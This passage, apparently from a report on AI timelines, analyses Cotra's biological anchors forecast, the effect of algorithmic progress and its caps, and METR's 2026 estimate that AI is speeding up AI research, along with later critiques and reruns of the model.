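Trammell still expects automation to speed up research greatly, and he doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion. AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, because every copy can start with the same knowledge and share its results immediately. Each copy could also become more capable, which would speed up research without adding researchers. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

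### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until recently, the part of these models where AI does the research was speculative. The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

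Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

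This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Outsiders also can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

The index measures capability overall, which depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. METR is nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. If so, efficiency must have accelerated by more than a factor of two. Let g_s be the growth rate of effective compute that comes from software and g_c the part that comes from physical compute. If total growth doubles while g_c stays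 the same, software progress has to speed up by a factor of

2 + g_c/g_s.

Software progress would have sped up by a factor of 3 if software and compute contributed equally before, or 2.5 if software contributed two-thirds. A halving time of 7.6 months would then have shortened to about three months or less.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this argument. (She now works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.) Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes that software progress is two to three times as fast. She also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so λ is about 0.5 for labour alone. Researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive to produce that speed-up. Ideas have also become harder to find during a year of fast progress, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally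 report a gain of about 12 times.

Cotra's estimate of labour depends heavily on the assumed λ. If λ were 1, AI would only have to make researchers two to three times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, which fits the higher estimate. But code is an input to research, and eight times as much code needn't mean eight times as much useful work.

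Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. METR also thinks that factors other than AI doing research probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. A constant trend with an occasional jump could describe such changes fairly well, so the case for the research-driven model depends on METR's judgement that AI is causing most of the current speed-up.

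The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, treats the assessment as a reason to expect much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make no new measurements but infer from METR's figures that AI has raised the overall rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. They then keep only the runs of their research-driven model that match this figure. In the median run, AI systems that a company would prefer to the best human research team arrive in February 2027. Simple extrapolations that leave out any further speed-up from automation mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

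Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026. A model that includes research feedback can therefore still get the pace wrong. The model was wrong about how much research AI would be doing by now, how much that research would help, or both.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks that capability gains produce much more research labour than he had expected, and that research effort produces slightly more progress. He changed his mind least about compute bottlenecks. The results are evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up, but not against the view that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. They also can't show how much algorithmic progress would continue if training runs stopped getting larger.

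## How much do the assumptions about algorithmic progress move the forecast date?

In Cotra's model, faster algorithmic progress alone barely changes when the higher anchors become affordable. She caps how far each compute requirement can fall, and even at her slow rates, the requirements for the higher anchors have nearly reached that limit by the time anyone can afford the training run. This matters if AI speeds up research, which could make halving times much shorter than the two to three and a half years she assumed.

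### Cotra's three scenarios

Cotra published three versions of the forecast, each with its own spreadsheet.

| Scenario | Probability by 2036 | Probability by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | about 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | about 2040 |

She rounded the best-guess figure for 2100 up from 78%. The outer scenarios are the most conservative and most aggressive views she found plausible, not the ends of a formal confidence interval.

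The three medians span 50 years. Published summaries of the scenarios don't list the halving times and caps behind them, so it isn't clear how much of the spread comes from algorithmic progress and how much from compute requirements, chip prices or spending. One known difference, according to Hadshar, is that the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million in the conservative scenario instead of $1 billion. That change alone would delay the medium-horizon median by only about four months, because spending still gets close to its ceiling of 1% of GDP by the mid-2040s.

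### Four settings for the same calculation

The table shows how the rate of algorithmic progress and the cap on it each affect the calculation that gave 2045 for the medium-horizon median. It changes only algorithmic progress and keeps Cotra's original chip prices and spending. The faster rate comes from Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year through new training techniques and better data. This rate is near the low end of the later measurements.

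| Anchor | No algorithmic progress | Cotra's rate and cap | 3 times a year, Cotra's cap | 3 times a year, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2037 | 2034 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2067 | 2045 | 2044 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | after 2100 | 2063 | 2063 | 2040 |

In the short-horizon row, the median requirement of 10^31 FLOP is 25,000 times what a developer can afford in 2025, a gap of 14.6 doublings. Cheaper chips and larger budgets close 0.9 doublings a year and would take 16.2 years alone. Cotra's three-year halving time for compute requirements adds a third of a doubling a year, which shortens this to 11.8 years. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 1.58 doublings a year, but it reaches the anchor's cap of two orders of magnitude in just over four years. Chips and budgets must supply the other eight doublings, which takes until 2034. Without the cap,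 the whole gap closes in 5.9 years.

Without algorithmic progress, the training run in the long-horizon anchor would not become affordable this century. Chip prices fall to the lowest level Cotra assumes in about 2078, and after that the amount of compute a developer can afford grows only as fast as the economy. In 2100 a developer could buy about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the anchor's 2020 requirement.

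For the two higher anchors, the second and third columns are nearly identical. Once an anchor's requirement has reached its floor, the training run becomes affordable when

C(t) = R₀ × 10^(−M).

The halving time h doesn't appear in this equation. The long-horizon requirement reaches its floor of 10^34 FLOP in 2052 at Cotra's rate, but a developer can't afford 10^34 FLOP until 2063. If the requirement reached the floor in 2033 instead, the developer would still have to wait until 2063.

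Each anchor therefore has a halving time below which faster progress does not change its median date. That threshold is about 16 months for the short-horizon anchor, 23 months for the medium-horizon anchor and 2.9 years for the long-horizon anchor. With Cotra's caps, progress of 10 times a year gives the same three median dates as progress of 3 times a year.

Cotra lengthened the measured halving time of 16 months, but this had little effect on the forecast. With 16 months for every anchor and the same caps, the short-horizon date would be three years earlier, the medium-horizon date five months earlier, and the long-horizon date unchanged. The forecast would change more if progress were slower than Cotra assumed. If the medium-horizon halving time were four years instead of two, the date would be seven years later, in 2052.

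### Raising the cap

With progress at 3 times a year, the dates respond strongly to larger caps.

| Added to Cotra's cap (orders of magnitude) | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2034 | 2044 | 2063 |
| 1 | 2031 | 2039 | 2056 |
| 2 | 2031 | 2036 | 2048 |
| 3 | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 4 | 2031 | 2036 | 2040 |

The "no cap" dates require total gains of 2.8, 5.0 and 7.3 orders of magnitude, not unlimited progress. Cotra capped the gains at 2, 3 and 4 orders. Most of the effect of removing the cap comes from the first two or three extra orders.

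Removing the long-horizon cap and speeding up algorithmic progress move the forecast date much more together than separately. At Cotra's two-year halving time, removing the cap brings the date forward from 2063 to 2057. Tripling efficiency every year with the cap in place leaves the date at 2063. Making both changes brings it forward to 2040. Someone who tests one input at a time in the spreadsheet could easily conclude that algorithmic progress has little effect on the date.

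These results also put rough limits on how much algorithmic progress could contribute to the gaps between Cotra's scenarios. Her conservative median is about 40 years later than her best guess, but removing all algorithmic progress delays the medium-horizon date by only 22 years. Judging by that anchor, other inputs must account for a large part of the delay. Her aggressive median is only about ten years earlier than her best guess, and uncapped progress at 3 times a year makes the medium-horizon date nine years earlier, so algorithmic progress alone could produce a shift of about that size.

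The same uncapped setting would also raise the near-term probabilities. By 2036, the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors would all be affordable. These anchors have a combined weight of 65%, and at least half of each distribution would be affordable, so the probability would be at least 32%, compared with 18% in the best guess. The probability would be higher than this minimum because the lifetime and short-horizon medians would have been affordable for years.

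### What the simplifications hide

The four-setting table covers only the medians of the anchors' distributions, which are very wide. At their low ends, faster progress does bring the date forward, even with the caps in place. If the long-horizon anchor's 2020 requirement turned out to be 10^34 FLOP, four orders of magnitude below its median, the training run would become affordable in about 2043 at Cotra's rate and about 2038 at a rate of 3x a year. A faster rate could therefore raise the forecast's probabilities for the 2030s while hardly moving the higher anchors' medians.

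Assuming that progress stops abruptly at the cap may also understate how much the rate matters. If progress instead slows in proportion to the room left under the cap, the medium-horizon date is about 2050 at Cotra's initial rate and 2045 if efficiency starts out tripling each year. For the long-horizon anchor, the dates are 2069 and 2063. This difference of five or six years matters, but it is still small compared with the effect of a larger cap.

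All four settings start algorithmic progress in 2025, as Cotra's spreadsheet does, and so leave out the progress made since 2020. Five years of threefold annual progress is a 243-fold gain. Including it would not change the capped dates, because the requirements reach the same floors by then anyway. It would bring the uncapped dates forward to 2028, 2032 and 2037.

The ceiling on spending, 1% of US GDP, matters less. The calculation puts it at $210 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives about $233 billion for 2021. Using the higher figure would bring the dates after 2041 forward by less than a year.

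### The forecasting tournament's inputs

A larger test used the full distributions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. Three of the questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs that Hadshar and the institute could put the answers into her model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one.

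| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 (2020), 3.8 × 10^18 (2022) | 7 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
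| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The forecast still moved 40 years later.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
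| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar attributes most of the difference to chip prices and spending, with spending growth the largest single factor. The medium-horizon median shows the same pattern. Replacing only the algorithmic halving time in Cotra's 2020 inputs with the superforecasters' figure moves the median from 2045 to 2044. Using only their chip prices moves it to 2052, and using only their spending forecasts moves it to 2066. Using all their inputs moves it to about 2081. The superforecasters expect spending to grow so slowly that the largest training run in 2100 costs about $17 billion, less than 1% of what Cotra's ceiling would allow by then.

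The answers on algorithms came from a question about image recognition, the kind of narrow task on which Cotra expected unusually fast progress. Hadshar therefore also tried lengthening the times in those answers by the factor Cotra had applied to her own figures. If the fast end of Cotra's evidence was 14 months and her fastest assumption was 24 months, that factor was about 1.7. Applying it lengthened 1.6 years to 2.72 years and barely changed the model's outputs.

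The caps on algorithmic progress explain why. At the superforecasters' prices and spending, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in about 2058 and the medium-horizon median in about 2081. Even with the longer halving time, the two medians reach their caps by 2043 and 2052, so the halving time doesn't affect either date. The check shows that the rate of algorithmic progress matters little when compute grows slowly and the caps are small, but it isn't evidence that the same holds with larger caps.

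### How much weight the tournament deserves

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had already passed two of the superforecasters' starting figures, their 2024 forecasts for the cost of the largest training run and for the FLOP that a dollar buys. The growth rate of spending, which delayed the forecast most, is harder to judge because Hadshar inferred it from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050. Many of the forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, reasoning that training costs had been stable at around $10 million and that large companies were cutting back. Cotra instead worked backwards from what a company could afford if it expected to build transformative AI.

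Epoch AI's analysis of training costs supports spending growth much closer to Cotra's. Its best guess is that the largest training run costs $380 million in 2025 and that the cost then grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every 18 months (with an interval of one to three years). Even doubling every three years is nearly three times as fast as the superforecasters' median. With Epoch AI's central figures, spending reaches the 1% ceiling in about 2040 and the medium-horizon date stays at 2045.

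The comparison of chip prices is partly unfair to the forecasters, because the tournament asked for the retail price at release, while Cotra's 2022 figure includes the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap in the starting price. The long-run gap depends more on whether new technologies such as optical computing make computation much cheaper.

The forecast for algorithms covers only 2024 to 2030, and Hadshar extended it to 2100. Forecasters who expected slower progress pointed out that researchers had recently focused on building very large models rather than efficient ones, and that very high growth rates tend not to last. Those who expected faster progress thought efficiency would become more valuable once the supply of compute limited what developers could train.

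The superforecasters wouldn't have accepted a median of 2090 as their own forecast. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. They apparently disagreed with parts of the model that the tournament's questions didn't cover.

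The experts' inputs produced similar results to the superforecasters', except that the experts' most aggressive answers gave a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050, the only tournament result above Cotra's. Too few AI specialists had answered the questions to analyse separately, so most of these experts worked on other risks, such as nuclear weapons or pandemics.

### Hadshar's inputs and Kokotajlo's objection

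Hadshar later chose her own inputs after reading both sides' arguments. She sided mostly with Cotra on chip prices and spending, and with the forecasters on algorithms. She cut Cotra's halving times by 35%, to between 1.3 and 2.3 years depending on the anchor. She did so partly because Kokotajlo had pointed her to the nine-month halving time for image recognition and argued that benchmarks miss entirely new abilities. But she made only a moderate correction because she thought Cotra's argument about narrow tasks was probably stronger.

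Hadshar's inputs gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2050, seven percentage points above Cotra's. Little of this increase can come from her halving time for the medium-horizon anchor. With her other inputs unchanged, that anchor's median compute requirement becomes affordable in 2043 with her halving time and about ten months later with Cotra's. Hadshar didn't adopt 53% as her own forecast because she had no settled view on how much compute transformative AI would have required in 2020.

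Kokotajlo replied that this distribution matters far more than any of the inputs she had examined, and is also the most subjective. Replacing only this distribution in Cotra's model with one he considered reasonable gave a median date of around 2030. A distribution more extreme than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future.

The medians support his ranking. With Cotra's rates and caps, the date ranges from 2029 to 2078 depending on the anchor. For the medium-horizon anchor, plausible changes to the assumptions about algorithmic progress move it between about 2036 and the early 2050s. That range is much narrower, but 15 years is still a substantial difference.

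How much the other inputs matter also depends on the compute requirement. Hadshar answered that the tournament's inputs move the median from about 2050 to about 2090 for someone who accepts Cotra's distribution. They matter much less for someone with Kokotajlo's view. With Cotra's prices and spending and a three-year halving time, a 2020 requirement of 3 × 10^28 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2030. Using all the superforecasters' inputs would delay that date by only five years, compared with 36 years for the medium-horizon median. Threefold algorithmic progress each year would bring the date forward by two and a half years, and the cap would not matter because the training run becomes affordable before the requirement reaches its floor.

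A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* makes both criticisms, arguing that the distribution should be substantially lower and might also fall faster than Cotra projected. The reviewer still recommends her framework because it can represent very different views. For example, someone who thinks data is the real obstacle can raise the 2020 requirement and replace the rate of algorithmic progress with an estimate of how quickly data collection improves.

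## Did underestimating algorithmic progress make the 2050 forecast too late?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that most of Cotra's forecast held up, but that one input, algorithmic progress, was too low and made the date too late. Spending and chip prices came out close to what she expected, but algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 or so she had assumed. By his account, effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6, and correcting this gives a date near 2030.

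Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so "too late" means later than most people now expect. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked how anyone could already call such a forecast wrong. Alexander answered that we can check the forecast's inputs before we can check its date, and that Cotra had changed her mind. He agreed that this was a judgement call.

### Two sets of growth figures

Alexander's numbers come from John Crox, who in 2025 updated Davidson's research-driven model with Epoch AI's data. In Crox's version, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original. The table compares both accounts with Cotra's inputs, converted to yearly multiples.

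| | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson's original | Measured (Alexander) | Measured (Crox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9× | about 2× | 3.6× | 4× |
| Algorithms | 1.2–1.4× | about 1.2× | 3.0× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.3–2.6× | 2.5× | 10.7× | 12× |

The measured totals differ only because Alexander uses a slightly lower figure for physical compute. The expected totals are harder to reconcile, since neither Cotra's inputs nor Davidson's give Alexander's 3.6. He also gives 3.6 for measured growth in physical compute, so he probably repeated that number by mistake.

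Using 2.5 instead makes the total error larger than Alexander reports, but a smaller share of it comes from algorithms. Davidson's yearly multiple was too low by a factor of about 2.4 for algorithms and about 2 for physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for only slightly more than half of the error.

This seems to contradict Alexander's praise for the compute forecast, but the praise is about the years up to 2025. Cotra expected the largest training run to grow from 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to 4 × 10^26 in 2025, which is fourfold a year. Alexander told his readers that her figure for 2025 was almost exactly right. (Two errors may have helped. Her price for computation was nearly ten times too high, by her own later estimate, and her $1 billion budget was more than twice Epoch AI's best guess.)

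Cotra's forecast slows to growth by a factor of 1.9 a year after 2025, but spending so far shows no sign of such a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, while Cotra forecasts a factor of 1.4 for training budgets. The company totals include spending on experiments and serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to the largest training run.

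Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Alexander points out that Cotra and Davidson ignored this factor. Epoch AI finds that the length of runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. This growth will probably end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because longer runs aren't worthwhile. Compute growth would then drop from 3.6 times a year to about 2.6, unless developers added chips faster. The omission matters less for Cotra than Alexander implies, because a longer run on the same chips costs more, and her budget covers the whole run.

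### What moved the date in the rerun

Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model and cutting the compute requirement for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude. He reports the effect of each change separately. Alexander writes as if the first change alone produced the 2030 date.

| Version of Davidson's model | Requirement (FLOP, with 2022 algorithms) | Full automation |
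|---|---|---|
| Original | 10^36 | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | 10^36 | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2 × 10^32 | 2032 |
| Both | 2 × 10^32 | late 2028 |

(The original date is 2040 here because Crox started from the best-guess settings. Davidson's median of 2043 comes from a distribution over the inputs.)

Faster growth alone, including faster growth in physical compute, brings the date forward by between five and six years, so better algorithms by themselves must account for less than that. The lower compute requirement alone brings the date forward by eight years.

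The new requirement depends on Crox's guess that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value. He estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

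The evidence for 2.5% is indirect. In METR's tests, models from that period did as well on research engineering problems as human researchers did in about four hours. To check the low end, Crox reasons that researchers might pay $500 a month for AI tools, or about 1% of a $500,000 salary. He thinks anything from 1% to 10% is plausible.

The faster algorithmic progress needed an adjustment too, because in Davidson's model it depends on research effort. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, illustrates the framework by supposing that a FLOP used with 2025 software is worth ten used with 2020 software. Growth of 3 times a year would make it worth 243. Crox kept the returns to research at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs until the model produced the measured rate:

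2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.

The original growth rate for those inputs was about 1.18 times a year. Growth of 2.4 times a year would multiply them more than 6,000-fold in ten years, which isn't credible unless AI does much of the research.

Crox knew that neither trend could continue indefinitely. In the central scenario of his separate spreadsheet, growth in physical compute slows from 4x a year to about 2.5x, and algorithmic progress slows from 3x to about 2.25x. The forecast date is still 2027 or 2028. His aggressive scenario gives 2026 and his conservative one 2035. Alexander cites the mean, 2030.

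The conservative scenario is the most informative about algorithms, because it assumes that they improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year, close to Cotra's fastest rate, and that the requirement is 10^35 FLOP. It still reaches full automation in the mid-2030s, because by then AI has started to speed up the research. Little time is left for the aggressive scenario, in which AI does all cognitive work by the end of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November found progress about twice as fast as before, which is far short of what that scenario describes.

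So the rerun supports a date near 2030, but not the claim that algorithmic progress explains most of the change.

### The same corrections in Cotra's model

The rerun used Davidson's model. To show how much Alexander's corrections would change Cotra's forecast, we have to put them into her own formula, with its caps. The table gives the year in which the median compute requirement for each of three anchors becomes affordable. It uses Alexander's measured rates from 2025 on and keeps Cotra's prices and spending ceiling.

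| Change to Cotra's inputs | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2037 | 2045 | 2063 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6× a year | 2034 | 2045 | 2063 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year | 2034 | 2044 | 2063 |
| Both | 2029 | 2044 | 2063 |
| Both, without caps | 2029 | 2034 | 2040 |
| Both, without caps, counting algorithmic progress since 2020 | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 |

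Faster growth in physical compute doesn't change the forecast dates for the two higher anchors. Spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2030 instead of 2041, but both dates come before the training run becomes affordable, and spending at the ceiling grows only with the economy. A cap on algorithmic progress would likewise limit the effect of faster progress.

Alexander's date appears in the last row, for the anchor with the largest weight, but reaching it requires four changes and a training run that costs about $200 billion in 2030. The median of the full model would probably be a few years later, as it was with Cotra's inputs.

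Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. Whether it would have depends on what the correction includes. Changing only the yearly rate moves the medium-horizon date by about a year. If the correction also removes the cap and counts progress since 2020, the date becomes 2032, which covers 13 of the 15 years between 2045 and 2030. This holds even with Cotra's slow growth in physical compute, and the training run costs about $13 billion. So Alexander is right that her treatment of algorithms could account for most of the error, but he describes the mistake as a rate of 30% a year, and the caps contributed more to the error.

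These results all assume that algorithmic progress reduces compute requirements by a factor of 3 a year, but the measurements allow much slower and much faster rates. With the last row's settings, the medium-horizon anchor gives 2037 if requirements halve every 16 months, a rate close to the small-scale estimates that separate the effect of algorithms from that of scale. It gives 2027 if requirements fall by a factor of 10 a year.

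The fastest estimates are hard to reconcile with the absence of transformative AI today. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects catch-up progress of about 20× a year. If that rate had applied to transformative AI since 2020, the medium-horizon run would have become affordable in late 2025, for about $2 billion. The absence of a transformative model is weak evidence, since a company may be able to afford a training run and not attempt it, but it suggests that catch-up rates don't fully carry over to transformative AI or that the true requirement is above that anchor's median.

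### Early warnings about this input

The blogger nostalgebraist had singled out this input in a critique that Alexander quotes. The main argument was that if Moore's law keeps making computation cheaper indefinitely, a developer can eventually afford almost any requirement, so most of the model adds little to that assumption. nostalgebraist also briefly noted how little research lay behind the forecast for algorithms, and complained that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things."

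Alexander calls nostalgebraist's warning spiritually correct, because a complicated model turned out to depend on one or two rough guesses. One of his readers thought that too generous, since nostalgebraist had been wrong about the direction. In the passage Alexander quotes, nostalgebraist only warns readers to trust the numbers less and gives no reason to expect an earlier date. In 2022, Hobbhahn did predict faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data than Cotra.

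A standard reply to such warnings appears in Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, as described in *Moore's Law*, an extract from Alexander's 2022 review. An imaginary Open Philanthropy says that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress, that it "isn't very sensitive" to that term, and that critics are welcome to set the term to something extreme. The model was insensitive to the term for the higher anchors, but only because of the caps.

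### Cotra's own revision

Cotra moved her median to 2040 well before Alexander wrote, mostly for other reasons. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and listed her reasons roughly in order of importance.

First, she lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon develop the remaining capabilities. If people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, and AI systems sped up the field tenfold, the same step would take about a year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model with a shorter horizon than automating all of them.

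Her second and third reasons also lowered the requirement. She no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

Algorithmic progress came fourth. She now wanted to model it as the result of investment in research rather than extend past trends. That investment would grow as AI products earned money and as AI took over parts of the research. This pointed to faster progress than her original trend, but she gave no new halving time and didn't mention the caps. In the comments, a reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year.

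Like Crox's rerun, her revision gets much of its effect from a lower starting compute requirement. Both results show that someone can reject the 2050 date without relying mainly on faster algorithmic progress. They don't show that she was wrong about the 2020 requirement, which nobody can observe.

Alexander thinks the anchors came out about right because the high and low ones cancel out. He says that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result, but that anchor's median is about seven years earlier than the full model's. He also thinks the shortest horizon has been ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and the world hasn't been transformed. This confuses METR's time horizon, which describes finished models, with Cotra's effective horizon, which describes training. Nobody has tested the median of her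 short-horizon anchor either, because even with 243-fold better algorithms, a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to only about 10^29 FLOP, a hundredth of that median.

### Did the conclusion come before the inputs?

The first commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that social pressure may have more or less settled Cotra's forecast in advance. If so, a correct figure for algorithmic progress would not have changed the forecast, because she would have adjusted another input until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra's views later moved in the same direction as the general mood, and that she attributed her 2022 changes mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

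Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing this input because hardly any other measurements existed. He added that even if she had adjusted the measured halving time in the other direction, the forecast would still have been far too late. The arithmetic mostly supports him. With the measured halving time of 16 months, no cap and her other inputs unchanged, the medium-horizon date is 2041. But she had much more freedom in setting the caps, which didn't come from any measurement. The commenter made a similar point about the 2022 update, whose long list of changes showed how many reasonable ways there were to get an earlier date.

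Cotra wrote that large revisions would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her an incentive to revise slowly. She also described pressure the other way, since most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon and she constantly heard that her dates were too late. These accounts don't establish what shaped the 2020 forecast. The superforecasters' inputs would have put the median around 2090, so someone looking only for a respectable answer could have defended a date much later than 2050.

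Yudkowsky objects to the method. He argues that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, forecasters should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo had got a median of about 2030 by going through the spreadsheet and changing each value he disagreed with. He replied that, in his case, working with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much. He also accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition still plays a central part in his forecasts.

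A critic who replied to Alexander on the forum LessWrong sides with Yudkowsky. The critic argues that rough estimates work when each guess is off by only a small factor and the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give a total error of less than a factor of five. The critic says this reasoning fails when nobody understands the quantities involved, and that averaging several anchors hides the problem. In the evolution anchor, for example, nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. The critic says an estimate that depends on the number of worms should make readers suspicious of the process that produced the other anchors too.

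Errors in growth rates are even less likely to cancel. Assuming growth of 1.3 times a year when the true rate is 3 times a year gives an error of about 4,000-fold after ten years. No plausible mistake in estimating the brain's computing power is likely to offset that by chance.

The critic also attributes the speed-up to reasoning models rather than to the usual kind of algorithmic improvement. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times more than the last. One commenter defended Cotra on this point, arguing that extra computation for each answer can't replace larger training runs for long because it soon costs more than hiring a person. The small size of the effect supports the commenter. At Alexander's rate of 10.7 times a year, the one-time tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated brings the date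 forward by about one year.
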